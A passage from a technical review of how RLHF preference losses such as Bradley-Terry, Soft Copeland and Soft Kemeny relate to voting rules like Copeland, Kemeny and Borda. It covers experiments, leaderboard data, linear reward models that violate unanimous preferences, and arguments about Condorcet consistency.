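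Majority-vote labels, which made the Bradley-Terry loss return the Copeland order, also combine the judgements on each pair before fitting. In the four-item profile, the six labels give A and B two wins each and C and D one win each. The Bradley-Terry fit to those labels is finite and scores A and B equally, 1.10 above C and D. Fitting the ordinary logistic loss to majority labels therefore recovers both Copeland winners, whereas the sharp form of Soft Copeland, applied to the separate votes, puts D first.

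## How closely do the losses match the voting rules in experiments?

An optimiser given a limited number of comparisons may not return the result that a proof about the minimum of a loss predicts. An and colleagues tested this on invented preferences, and Lanctot and colleagues tested it mostly on real rankings and game results. Older work on search engines and recent data from AI leaderboards show how often the voting rules disagree with each other on real data.

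### Four kinds of invented preferences

An and colleagues compared the Bradley-Terry loss with Soft Copeland and Soft Kemeny on 5, 7 or 9 items. They took preference probabilities from four structures: transitive utilities, near-tie utilities, sharply transitive utilities and a majority cycle. They drew random labels from those probabilities and fitted one free score per item, so any difference in results should come from the loss. They varied the temperature and, for Soft Copeland, β and λ. For each fit, they recorded whether the top item was the Copeland winner and measured the Kendall distance between the fitted ranking and the Kemeny ranking.

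In the reported experiments, the Bradley-Terry loss misses the Copeland winner in the cyclic and near-tie settings and stays far from the Kemeny ranking in all four settings. Soft Kemeny gets much closer to the Kemeny ranking. Soft Copeland finds the Copeland winner reliably "when a stable majority structure exists", but is sensitive in cases close to a tie. The results appear as plots and a prose summary, without a table of values.

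The cyclic result is expected, but the other three conflict with the theory. If every preference share rises with the gap between two utilities, the shares satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. On balanced data with enough comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit then returns the order of the utilities, which is also the Copeland order and the Kemeny ranking. Its distance to the Kemeny ranking should therefore be zero, even when the utilities are nearly tied. The near-tie profile from earlier sections behaves differently because no set of utilities could produce its shares.

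### What could explain the gap

Sampling error is one possible cause. Suppose five items have Bradley-Terry scores spaced 0.05 apart, so each beats the next in about 51% of comparisons. The table gives the expected share of pairs that a balanced fit misorders and the expected share in which the sample majority favours the wrong item.

| Comparisons per pair | Pairs misordered by the Bradley-Terry fit | Pairs with a wrong sample majority |
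|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A small sample could therefore produce a fit far from the true order. But the sample majorities are wrong even more often, and Soft Kemeny follows those majorities as far as cycles allow. Sampling error alone is therefore no reason to expect Soft Kemeny to come closer to the true order than Bradley-Terry.

An and colleagues do not say whether they computed the reference Kemeny ranking from the sampled labels or from the true probabilities. If they used the sampled labels, Soft Kemeny's target was exactly the reference ranking, and Bradley-Terry could look worse even if its ranking was closer to the true order.

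Neither version of this explanation works well for the sharply transitive setting. If each of five items beats every lower one in 95% of comparisons, the fit orders neighbouring items correctly almost every time, even with 20 comparisons per pair. The sample majorities would almost always be right too, so both possible references would be the same ranking.

Optimisation is another possible explanation, although stopping too early is not enough by itself. If all scores start equal and the data are balanced, the first full gradient step puts them in Borda order under all three losses, which is already the correct order in the transitive settings. If the scores start at random values, however, a short run could preserve part of their initial order.

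A low temperature could also keep training from reaching the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss. Changing the temperature rescales the scores at the minimum without changing their order, which agrees with the description of Bradley-Terry's results as stable across temperatures. But at a temperature of 0.05 the loss curves 400 times as sharply as at 1, so a step size that works at 1 could repeatedly overshoot the minimum.

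Ties matter most in the cyclic setting. With an odd number of items, a cycle can be perfectly symmetric, as when each of five items beats the next two by the same margin. All five are then Copeland winners, and there are five Kemeny rankings. A method that returned one of these rankings at random would always be correct, but its average normalised distance from whichever one the program used as its reference would be 0.40, only slightly better than the 0.50 for a random ranking.

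The paper's text does not specify the utilities, the number of comparisons per pair, the number of random seeds, the optimiser, the tie-breaking rule, or whether the Kendall distance is normalised. An and colleagues have released their code. The sharply transitive setting with a large sample would be a good first check, since a correct Bradley-Terry fit should have a distance of zero there.

In the three settings based on utilities, a match with Copeland's rule cannot show that Soft Copeland follows that rule instead of Kemeny's, which is the rule its sharp limit follows. The two rules choose the same winner whenever a Condorcet winner exists, and these settings have one unless the best items tie exactly. Only the cyclic setting could separate the rules, and only if the cycle is uneven enough for them to choose different winners.

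### Mixing groups with different preferences

In a second experiment, An and colleagues gave each of several hidden contexts its own utility function, drew one context for each comparison, and varied how often each appeared. They report that Bradley-Terry often fails to rank a Condorcet winner first, while Soft Kemeny always ranks it first and comes closest to the Kemeny ranking. They also report that Soft Copeland selects the Condorcet winner "whenever it is stable", but they do not define "stable", so it is hard to say what result would have counted against the claim.

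This experiment fits the theory better, because pooling groups can break strong stochastic transitivity. How often Bradley-Terry fails depends heavily on the groups, though. Suppose a share w of comparisons comes from a group that ranks A > B > C > D > E, and the rest from a group that ranks B > C > D > E > A. If w is above one half, A is the Condorcet winner and the larger group's ranking is the Kemeny ranking. The Borda score is 4w for A and 4 − w for B, so a balanced fit behaves as follows:

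| Share of the larger group | Place of A in the Bradley-Terry fit | Normalised Kendall distance to the Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | Third | 0.20 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | Second | 0.10 |
| Above 0.80 | First | 0.00 |

With similar groups, the share needed to put A first rises to 0.86 for seven items and 0.89 for nine.

Suppose the smaller group instead ranks the items in reverse order, E > D > C > B > A. The two groups disagree about every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit matches the Kemeny ranking for every w above one half. An experimenter could therefore make Bradley-Terry fail for most mixtures or for none by changing one group's ranking. Without the utility functions, the reported failures show that the problem can occur but not much about how common it is.

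The third experiment plots the average gradient size against the gap between two scores, and An and colleagues use the shapes of the curves to explain the other results. The explanation is weak for Bradley-Terry and Soft Kemeny because their curves can have the same shape. Let s be the model's probability that the first of two items beats the second, and let t be the temperature. The Soft Kemeny gradient has size s(1 − s)/t whichever item wins. The Bradley-Terry gradient has size (1 − s)/t when the first item wins and s/t when it loses. If s equals the actual share of comparisons that the first item wins, the Bradley-Terry average is 2s(1 − s)/t, twice the Soft Kemeny size.

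The important difference between the two losses is how they respond to a result that contradicts a wide gap. Such results are rare when the model fits well, so this difference barely shows in the averages.

### Rankings from PrefLib

Lanctot and colleagues used 12,680 preference profiles from PrefLib, a public archive of preference data from elections, competitions and surveys. They could compare their method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, with exact Kemeny rankings on the 865 profiles (about 7%) that have at most ten items. The average normalised Kendall distance between the two rankings ranged from 0 to 0.043. For ten items, 0.043 would mean about two misordered pairs out of 45.

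The loss is not convex, so an optimiser could stop at a much worse solution. These figures are good evidence that this rarely happens on small profiles. They are weaker evidence that the loss improves on Bradley-Terry, because a Bradley-Terry fit could also be within one or two pairs of the Kemeny ranking if most voters in a profile broadly agree.

The method did worse on large profiles. When a profile had more than 500 items and a Condorcet winner, the method put that winner first only 56% of the time, though a random choice would do so less than 0.2% of the time.

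The theorem on Condorcet winners applies only at the exact minimum of the sigmoid loss. If training with that loss fails to identify the Condorcet winner, either the optimiser did not reach the minimum or other items shared the top score. Both become more likely on a long list. If 500 items are spread evenly over the default range from 0 to 100, neighbours are only 0.2 apart. At a temperature of 1, swapping two neighbours changes the loss on a comparison between them by only 0.10, compared with almost 1 for a fully separated pair. A wider range or a lower temperature would make the change for neighbours larger, but would also flatten the slope of the loss for pairs that are far apart in the wrong order.

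### Sparse tournaments and Diplomacy

The other two tests have no complete table of head-to-head results. In the first, Lanctot and colleagues simulated noisy tournaments with a known true ranking and removed part of the data. Of the several methods compared, Soft Condorcet Optimization came closest to the true ranking when at least 59% of the data was missing, but the claim does not cover fuller data.

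In most simulated tournaments, better players win more often against every opponent, so the majority order is the same as the true order. Bradley-Terry, Copeland and Kemeny then all have the same target on complete data. Such a test is useful to someone with few results, but it measures how well each method handles missing data more than which voting rule it follows.

The second test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, with 52,958 human players in all. Lanctot and colleagues fitted rankings to some of the games, then counted how many of the 21 pairs of players in each held-out game the rankings put in the wrong order.

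| Method | Misordered pairs per game | Share of the 21 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 8.05 to 8.10 | 0.38 to 0.39 |
| Elo | 8.34 | 0.40 |
| Copeland | 8.34 | 0.40 |
| Random ranking | 10.50 | 0.50 |

The improvement over Elo is real but small, about one more correctly ordered pair every three or four games. All the methods are much closer to each other than to perfect prediction. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the same players can finish in a different order in their next game.

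The improvement should not be credited to Kemeny's rule alone, because the data are sparse and unbalanced. The average player appears in only 4.1 games, and all the games together cover fewer than one in 2,000 of the 1.4 billion possible pairs of players. Elo's link to the Borda order requires balanced data, so it does not apply here. Many of the pairs that played probably met only once, so their "majority" is a single result. Counting majority wins also favours people who have played many opponents, which may be why Copeland did no better than Elo.

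The comparison also depends on the measure. The sigmoid loss is a smooth version of the number of misordered pairs, so it should do well on a test that counts them. Elo also predicts how likely each result is, which this test does not measure. Elo could do better on a test of predicted probabilities, because the sigmoid loss tends to exaggerate the gaps between scores.

### Search rankers and simulated clicks

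An older experiment, in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2018; first version 2015), counted how often different voting rules choose the same winner. The paper studied algorithms for selecting which pair of items to compare next. The items were 136 rankers, each ordering documents for a search query by a single feature, such as PageRank.

To compare two rankers, Zoghi and colleagues mixed the two lists of documents into one and simulated a user who clicked on results based on experts' relevance labels. The clicks showed which ranker the user preferred. They ran 400,000 of these comparisons for each of the 9,180 pairs of rankers. They then drew 10,000 random subsets of the rankers for each subset size and looked up the winners in the resulting tables of preference shares.

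The table gives the percentage of subsets in which two rules' winners overlapped. The maximal lottery, called the von Neumann winner in the paper, counts as overlapping if it gives the other rule's winner a positive probability. The random-walk winner is the item that a walk guided by the preference shares visits most often.

| | Maximal lottery | Borda | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 99.94% | 51.49% | 56.15% |
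| Maximal lottery | – | 77.66% | 82.11% |
| Borda | – | – | 94.81% |

Every pair had the same number of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit to the separate results would have chosen the Borda winner, and therefore a Copeland winner only about half the time. That rate is well above chance for subsets of dozens of rankers, but it is poor if the goal is to find a Copeland winner. With 400,000 comparisons per pair, sampling error can explain very little of the disagreement between the Borda and Copeland winners.

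However, all the subsets come from one table of 136 rankers. Any two subsets of 130 rankers share at least 124 of them, so thousands of large subsets can repeat the same disagreement. The 51.49% describes these 136 rankers well, but it is not an estimate from thousands of separate electorates. It is also not a Condorcet match rate, because it includes subsets that have no Condorcet winner.

The results also depend on how users are simulated. The figures come from an "informational" click model, in which the user wants to learn about several sides of a topic and tends to keep reading after finding a highly relevant document. Under this model, the full set of 136 rankers has no Condorcet winner, and the chance that a random subset has one falls quickly as the subset grows. Under either of two other standard click models, the same full set does have a Condorcet winner. Zoghi and colleagues suggest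 that users who read further down the list are more likely to produce cycles. If so, the way people judge the same items can determine whether a Condorcet winner exists.

Near-ties were less of an obstacle than the smallest gap would suggest. One of the algorithms avoids settling contests that cannot change the Copeland winner. For the full table, the smallest gap relevant to this algorithm is about 38 times the smallest gap overall. This reduces the corresponding term in its guarantee by the square of that ratio, a factor of 1,419. Many of the closest contests were evidently between rankers that had no chance of winning.

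### Leaderboards of AI systems

Leaderboards are the most visible use of the Bradley-Terry model for AI systems. Chatbot Arena at first used Elo ratings, updated after each comparison. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena later switched to a rescaled Bradley-Terry score. The paper calls ranking by average win rate the naive alternative, and notes that Bradley-Terry can rank systems that have never been compared directly.

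On balanced data, the naive alternative would give the same ranking as Bradley-Terry. The two methods differ on the Arena because systems face different opponents different numbers of times. Bradley-Terry corrects for the strength of those opponents, which is an advantage if the model is roughly right.

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a leaderboard can rank systems that have never met by assuming that preferences are transitive. The votes do not test this assumption for those systems until they meet. As the near-tie profile showed, a fit can put the wrong one of two leading items first if they never meet. It is therefore more worrying when two leading systems have not met than when a leader has not met a system that loses to everyone.

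A public set of Arena votes contains a Condorcet winner. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) tabulates preference shares among selected systems and finds that users preferred GPT-4 to each of the others more than half the time. The same table violates stricter conditions on transitivity and noise, though some violations may be due to chance because the shares come from samples.

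These votes are closer to real use than simulated clicks, and they show that a leaderboard can have a clear majority winner even when the vote shares do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. But the analysis doesn't compare Bradley-Terry with a Condorcet rule, and GPT-4's majorities alone do not guarantee it first place in a balanced Bradley-Terry fit. The result also covers only the selected systems, and GPT-4 would no longer be the majority winner if it lost to even one newer system.

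### Real and constructed profiles

Constructed profiles show that two rules can disagree, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens, because whoever constructs them picks them to produce a disagreement.

Results on recorded and semi-recorded data are more mixed. In Diplomacy, the choice of method changed the accuracy of the predicted order by only one or two percentage points. Among the search rankers, the Borda and Copeland winners differed about half the time. These results are compatible because two long rankings can agree on nearly every pair and still have different winners. But the two datasets are very different, and the search rankers' users were simulated, so the 51.49% figure may not be typical of people.

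Bradley-Terry and Kemeny sometimes agree on real data. In Dykstra's taste test, the Bradley-Terry order, 2 > 3 > 4 > 1, matches the majority on all five pairs that the tasters compared, and is one of two Kemeny rankings. Sorting by total wins would have put variant 1 second, although it lost every pairwise majority, because the tasters compared it with variant 2 so often. In this small dataset, correcting for unequal numbers of comparisons mattered more than the choice between Bradley-Terry and Kemeny.

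None of these figures shows how often a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the Condorcet winner first on real human ballots. Researchers could measure this on the 865 small PrefLib profiles by fitting the Bradley-Terry loss to balanced comparisons from each set of ballots and counting the Condorcet winners it misses. They could also report the added disagreement with voters, which would show whether most misses are narrow, as in the near-tie profile, or the fit often contradicts large majorities.

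## What changes when one model scores every item from shared features?

The proofs and experiments so far let each item's score vary independently. A reward model instead computes every score from features that the responses share, so raising one score changes others. The model may then be unable to produce scores that give the Borda order, and the best fit can rank a response below one that every voter likes less.

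### Items as vectors

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version of this problem, which they call linear social choice. Each item c is a vector x_c of d numbers, its features. A reward is a vector θ of d weights, and an item's score is the weighted sum of its features:

r(c) = θ · x_c = θ_1 x_c1 + … + θ_d x_cd

Each voter also has a vector of weights, unknown to the analyst, and ranks the items by the resulting scores. The model describes a neural network in which training adjusts only the final linear layer.

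Some rankings are impossible in this model. If B's vector is halfway between A's and C's, B's score is always the average of theirs, so no weights can put B first. Ge and colleagues call a ranking feasible if some weights produce it without ties. With m items, every set of score differences is possible only if the items' vectors differ in m − 1 independent directions. In that case, the results for free scores still apply.

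They test rules against two requirements. The first, Pareto optimality, requires the output to rank a above b if every voter prefers a to b. The second, pairwise majority consistency, applies here only when the majority order is feasible.

A free-score Bradley-Terry fit already fails the second requirement, as the five-voter profile showed, but it meets the first when every voter ranks every item. If all voters prefer i to j, anyone who prefers j to a third item k also prefers i to k. So i does at least as well as j against every third item, and its Borda score is higher.

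With linear rewards, minimising the total loss can fail both requirements. Ge and colleagues prove this when the loss on each comparison is a function ℓ of the loser's score minus the winner's, provided ℓ can fall below its value at zero and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The Bradley-Terry, exponential and hinge losses all meet these conditions. The failures occur even when every voter supplies a complete ranking, so they don't depend on missing or unbalanced comparisons.

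### A unanimous preference reversed

Ge and colleagues' proof uses six items, consisting of three originals and a near-copy of each. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, need only four, two of them nearly identical. The table uses this four-item arrangement with rounder coordinates.

| Item | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score in the linear Bradley-Terry fit |
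|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.018 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20 | −10 | 0.57 |
| D | 21 | −12 | 0.81 |

Two voters care only about feature 1 and rank D > C > A > B. One voter cares only about feature 2 and ranks A > B > C > D. All three prefer A to B, but the fitted model ranks D > C > B > A. It also fails pairwise majority consistency, because the majority order is D > C > A > B, which the model could produce with weights (1, 0).

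The fitted reward penalises both features, with weights of −0.04 on feature 1 and −0.14 on feature 2, even though each voter likes more of one feature and is indifferent to the other.

Suppose first that A and B are the same item, with a score of 0. The voters prefer both C and D to it by two to one, and D to C by two to one. The best scores would be 0.52 for C and 0.88 for D. There are only two weights, so matching these scores fixes them at −0.08 and −0.22. If A now moves slightly away from B in a direction that all the voters like, those weights give A a negative score.

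The unanimous preference for A pulls the weights upwards, but not far enough for A's score to reach B's. The two scores would be equal only if the weights summed to zero, and even the best such weights would raise the total loss over the eighteen comparisons by 0.02. C and D have much larger feature values than A, so a change in the weights that barely moves A's score moves theirs a lot.

The gap between A and B is only 0.018, but the same weights score every other item. A new response with features (10, 10) would score −1.83, and the model would give it a 14% chance of beating B, although all three voters would prefer it to B. Training an AI system to increase this reward would push it to reduce both features.

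With free scores, the same eighteen comparisons produce a ranking with D first, A and C tied for second, and B last. This ranking does not reflect the majority preference for C over A, but it respects the unanimous preference.

### Disagreement as a limit on the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the reversal by a limit on the size of the weights. When voters disagree about a pair, a wide gap between the two items' scores incurs a high loss whichever item is ahead, because some votes contradict it. Disagreement therefore keeps the weights small. Comparisons between items whose features differ greatly, or differ in a direction that occurs often in the data, have the most influence on how the fit sets those small weights.

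Limiting the length of the weight vector can make the fitted model rank items wrongly even when there is only one voter. In one example, the voter's weights are (ε, 1) for some ε between 0 and 1, and the items are at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−δ, δ), where δ is very small. The voter prefers the third item to the second. If the weight vector must have length 1, the best fit puts almost all of that length on feature 1, because this widens the large gap in score between the first item and the other two. The fitted model then ranks the second item above the third. Without the limit, the weights could grow in the voter's direction until every comparison had almost no loss.

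Hollender and Kraiczy think Pareto optimality matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles instead of people. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, an AI model judges which of two responses better follows a stated principle. A Pareto failure would then give the lower reward to a response that is both more helpful and less toxic. With many human raters, unanimous preferences are rare, so the requirement seldom applies. Treating each principle as a fixed direction in the model's features is a simplification, based on evidence that some concepts are roughly linear in such features.

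### Majority labels and leximax Copeland

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward to only the majority's verdict on each pair satisfies one requirement, pairwise majority consistency. This holds for any loss that never decreases as the loser's score rises relative to the winner's, and that can fall below its value when the two scores are equal. In the four-item example, this fit gives D > C > A > B, which also keeps A above B.

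But they also prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority directions fails Pareto optimality on some profile. Such a rule can't distinguish a unanimous preference from a narrow majority, and when the majority order is infeasible, it must reverse at least one majority. In their construction, for every feasible ranking the rule could return, there is a profile with the same majorities in which all voters agree on the order of some pair and the ranking reverses it.

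Their alternative therefore keeps track of unanimous preferences separately. It is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, and it works as follows:

1. Find each item's Copeland score, its number of majority wins.
2. Require every unanimously preferred item to rank above the item it beats.
3. Among the items that some feasible ranking can put first under these requirements, choose the one with the highest Copeland score.
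4. Keep that item in first place and choose the second in the same way, then continue down the list.

The requirements in step 2 never conflict, because every voter's ranking is feasible and respects all unanimous preferences. When the Copeland order is feasible, the rule returns it.

Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies both requirements and two more: an item that a majority of voters rank first comes first, and an item in first place stays there if a voter moves it up. An item can take a given place if some set of weights satisfies a list of linear inequalities, which standard software can check quickly. The number of checks grows with the square of the number of items.

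The rule requires more information about each pair than a Bradley-Terry fit does, though not complete rankings. It depends on which item the majority prefers in each pair and whether that preference is unanimous, and both are hard to establish from one judgement per pair. A sample can easily look unanimous when the population is not, and one mistaken label can hide a preference that everyone shares.

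The rule also returns a ranking rather than a unique reward. Many weight vectors can produce the same ranking of the listed items but different rankings of new ones, so the guarantee does not extend to responses outside the list. The rule does not minimise a smooth loss either, which makes it hard to use in ordinary neural network training.

Like the ordinary Copeland rule, leximax Copeland fails separability: two groups of voters that get the same ranking may get a different one when combined. A linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the feasible ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with voters, keeps separability but loses Pareto optimality. Requiring the ranking to respect unanimous preferences restores Pareto optimality but loses separability.

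With linear rewards and a low temperature, Soft Kemeny's sigmoid loss favours the linear Kemeny ranking, which can violate unanimous preferences. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with Soft Kemeny would therefore not reliably preserve those preferences either.

### More flexible rewards

Letting the reward be more complicated than a weighted sum solves the problem in the four-item example. A quadratic function of the two features can give the four items any scores, so its best fit is the free-score fit, with A above B.

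Hollender and Kraiczy show that no fixed polynomial degree guarantees Pareto optimality or pairwise majority consistency on every dataset. Their theorem covers losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero, including the Bradley-Terry loss. For any degree k, they show that the best polynomial reward of degree k can fail both properties on a dataset with k(k + 1) + 2 items, which is four items for linear rewards, eight for quadratic and fourteen for cubic. This can happen with only two features and three voters, even though each voter's own preferences are linear.

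The proof extends the four-item construction with extra items, placed so that only one polynomial of degree k can give all of them their best scores. That polynomial is −x − y, which falls as either feature rises. The two nearly identical items then come out in the wrong order, as A and B did.

A reward whose degree is fixed in advance can fail on some dataset, but for any given dataset of distinct items, a high enough degree always allows free scores. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a flexible reward model will fail on the data a developer has. Free scores on those data also don't guarantee anything about new responses.

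They prove a similar Pareto failure for small neural networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. For every width of at least two units, the failure occurs for some finite limit on the size of the network's parameters. The number of items the construction needs grows roughly with the cube of the width.

Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their results assume fixed features, whereas developers often train a reward model's internal layers as well.

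### Changing the comparisons

Better comparison data can help where a more flexible reward does not. For linear voters, a comparison between a and b depends only on the difference between their feature vectors. The direction of the difference determines which item each voter prefers, and its length determines how strongly the comparison affects the loss. In the four-item example, the difference between D and B is about 170 times as long as the one between A and B.

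This allows a version of Pareto optimality that also covers unseen items. If every voter prefers to move in some direction, the fitted reward must increase in that direction. For the two kinds of voter above, this requires that neither weight be negative and at least one be positive.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit meets this condition when the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and all have length 1. The loss must be convex, never decreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero, and at least two voters must have different directions. In their proof, for weights of a given length, each voter's loss falls as the weights turn towards that voter's direction. If a reward fell in a direction that everyone likes, the weights could turn towards every voter at once and lower every voter's loss, so the reward could not have been the best fit.

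When comparison directions are uniform, the weights θ fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss point exactly along the average of the voters' unit vectors. Where the loss's derivative is zero, the sum of predicted wins, each multiplied by its comparison's direction, equals the same sum for observed wins. By symmetry, the predicted sum points along θ and the observed sum points along the voters' average. With two voters at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), the fitted direction is (2, 1), which puts A above B.

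The same calculation shows why majority consistency still fails. Two of the three voters have weights (1, 0), so they determine the majority preference in every direction, and only a reward pointing along (1, 0) would always match it. A reward pointing along (2, 1) gives C and D equal scores, although two voters prefer D. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority consistency fails for strictly convex losses in general. They also question whether it is desirable here, because it would force the reward to switch completely to one direction when support for that direction rose from 49% to 51%.

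Even when difference vectors are spread uniformly over all directions, the Bradley-Terry fit can fall outside the range of the voters' own directions if the vectors vary in length. In one counterexample, the difference vectors trace an ellipse slightly taller than it is wide, and two nearly opposite groups of voters have almost equal weight. The fitted direction then lies just outside the range between the two groups. Random variation in length does not cause this if it is bounded and has the same distribution for every direction and every voter.

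The analyst can easily correct for length by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. On the four-item data, that correction alone changes the fitted weights to about 1.6 and 1.0 and the order to C > D > A > B. This restores the unanimous preference but still ranks C above D, against the majority. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because the data contain only six directions, and other datasets may need new or reweighted comparisons in addition to the length correction.

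Covering all directions is much harder when a model has thousands of features instead of two. The theorem assumes a continuous spread of comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many sampled comparisons are enough.

### Lost information and visible cycles

In the four-item example, every item had a different vector. Two items can also have identical features, and then any reward must give them the same score. Dong and colleagues study this case and allow the score to be any function of the features, so items with different features can again be scored independently.

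Let p be the true preference share for a pair, and q the average share over all the pairs that the features can't distinguish from it. The excess loss is the gap between a reward's loss and that of a model with a separate, correct probability for every pair. It splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average KL(p ‖ q) + average KL(q ‖ σ(score gap))

The first part is the information the features discard. The second part, which Dong and colleagues call the agreement cost, is the scores' failure to match even the averaged shares.

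The paper's example has three responses with features (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. The preferences form the symmetric cycle, with majority shares of 2/3. A reward that uses only the first feature must give A and C the same score, so it predicts 1/2 for that pair. A reward that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, but no scores can fit the whole cycle.

The table gives both parts of the excess loss for this example and for the earlier uneven cyclic profile with the same features. Each figure is the total over one comparison of each pair, at the best possible scores.

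| Preferences | Features used | Information lost | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric cycle | First only | 0.170 | 0 | 0.170 |
| Symmetric cycle | Both | 0 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Cyclic profile | First only | 0.178 | 0 | 0.178 |
| Cyclic profile | Both | 0 | 0.147 | 0.147 |

Adding the second feature turns lost information into agreement cost, but the total can't rise at the best scores, because a reward with both features can always ignore the second one. Dong and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which both the smallest and the largest sets of features can be suboptimal. Their claim about the largest set is too strong when scores are unrestricted and fitted exactly, and the larger set preserves every distinction the smaller one makes.

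Their argument for the tradeoff rests on a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2E + (ℓ² / 2) · P

Here E is the average squared difference between p and q. P is the chance that three random responses form a cycle in which every majority share is at least 1/2 + δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided pair. ℓ is log((1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ)). As the features become finer, E falls and the guaranteed minimum for P rises.

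The bound can change even when the smallest excess loss stays the same. In the symmetric cycle, for two responses drawn at random with repeats allowed, the bound drops from 0.037 with one feature to 0.012 with two, while the smallest excess loss is 0.038 in both cases.

The agreement cost can also arise without cycles. In the four-item example, the majorities form a ranking, and no information is lost because all the vectors differ. The linear fit still has an agreement cost of 0.73 per voter. Free scores would reduce it to 0.45, and the other 0.29 comes from requiring the reward to be linear.

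### Jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues measured the two parts on synthetic preferences and three real datasets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot conversations. They converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences. For the real datasets, they used pretrained language models to turn each joke, sushi type or response into features, then varied the number of feature dimensions. Items with identical features shared one Bradley-Terry score.

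On Jester and Sushi, the lost information fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. MT-Bench showed the same two trends, but Dong and colleagues say only that the total "may be" lowest at an intermediate number. They present these results as curves without numerical values, so they don't establish how large the effect is on any of the three datasets.

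The opposite trends support the split, but the split does not explain the intermediate minimum. In the synthetic experiment, each larger feature set contains the smaller ones, so adding features could not have raised the total for exactly fitted scores. Stopping gradient descent too early could produce a rise, as could a real-data procedure in which the larger feature sets lost some earlier distinctions. The DPO curves are also not best fits, because Dong and colleagues kept the trained system fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group of items.

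A developer could still do better with fewer features when data are scarce, because a flexible model can fit noise. But this is ordinary overfitting, which can happen without any cycles.

Dong and colleagues also study training that alternates between two steps. One updates the features and reward, and the other shifts the responses towards those with higher reward. They prove that this process can settle only where every response it still produces has the same reward, so the reward no longer ranks them. Over ten rounds on synthetic data, the total excess loss increased. Each round changes which responses are compared, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the new responses are easier to tell apart or that preferences among them contain fewer cycles.

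## Is it a defect to miss the Condorcet winner?

An and Du list violations of Condorcet consistency among the known faults that RLHF inherits from Borda's rule. Social choice theorists have long disagreed about whether such violations are a fault. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, cite a series of papers in which Saari defends Borda's rule and Risse defends Copeland's. The answer depends on what the ranking is for. People may want it to recover a true order, to give them as much as possible of what they value, or to stay the same when someone adds or removes an option.

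### Recovering a true order

Suppose that a true ranking exists and that every judgement is correct with the same probability p, which is above 1/2. If a candidate ranking contradicts K of the N judgements, the probability of the data under that ranking is

p^(N − K) · (1 − p)^K = p^N · γ^K, where γ = (1 − p) / p

Since γ is less than 1, the ranking with the smallest K, the Kemeny ranking, is the most likely one for every p. The Bradley-Terry model instead assumes fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is wider.

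The most likely ranking doesn't always begin with the item most likely to be best. An item's chance of being best is the total probability of the rankings that put it first. In the five-voter profile, the rankings with C first have Kemeny costs of 4 and 9, and those with A first have 5 and 6. C > A > B is always the most likely single ranking, but two fairly likely rankings put A first and only one puts C first. The table assumes that all six rankings were equally likely before the vote.

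| p | Chance that C is best | Chance that A is best | Chance that B is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Below a p of about 0.594, the best guess is A, the Borda and Bradley-Terry winner. In *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, Procaccia, Reddi and Shah credit Young with discovering this effect in 1988 and prove a more general version. For any fixed number of items and votes, once p is close enough to 1/2, the item most likely to be best is one with the most pairwise wins. This is because γ is then 1 − ε for some small ε, and γ^K is almost 1 − εK. An item's chance of being best therefore depends on the average K of the rankings that put it first, and each extra win lowers that average by one.

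Their motivation was EteRNA, an online game in which players propose RNA designs and a laboratory can test only a few. The aim is to test at least one excellent design, and choosing the designs with the most wins does this best when judgements are very noisy. In their experiments, this method also outperformed the alternatives at more practical noise levels.

The result favours Borda's rule only when votes are few relative to the noise. If fifty voters had the same rankings in the same proportions, A would be the better guess only for p below 0.51, and so low a p is implausible when all fifty prefer A to B. Even with five voters, C is the better guess at the p that best fits the data. That p is 11/15, or about 0.73, because the ranking C > A > B agrees with eleven of the fifteen pairwise judgements.

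The choice between the two error assumptions is harder. Equal accuracy suits mistakes such as lapses of attention, which can happen on any pair. Bradley-Terry suits mistakes caused by limited perception, since a taster who confuses the two best coffees should rarely confuse the best with the worst. We can't choose between them from the five-voter data, because the fifteen results are only about 1.35 times as probable under the best Bradley-Terry fit as under the best equal-accuracy fit.

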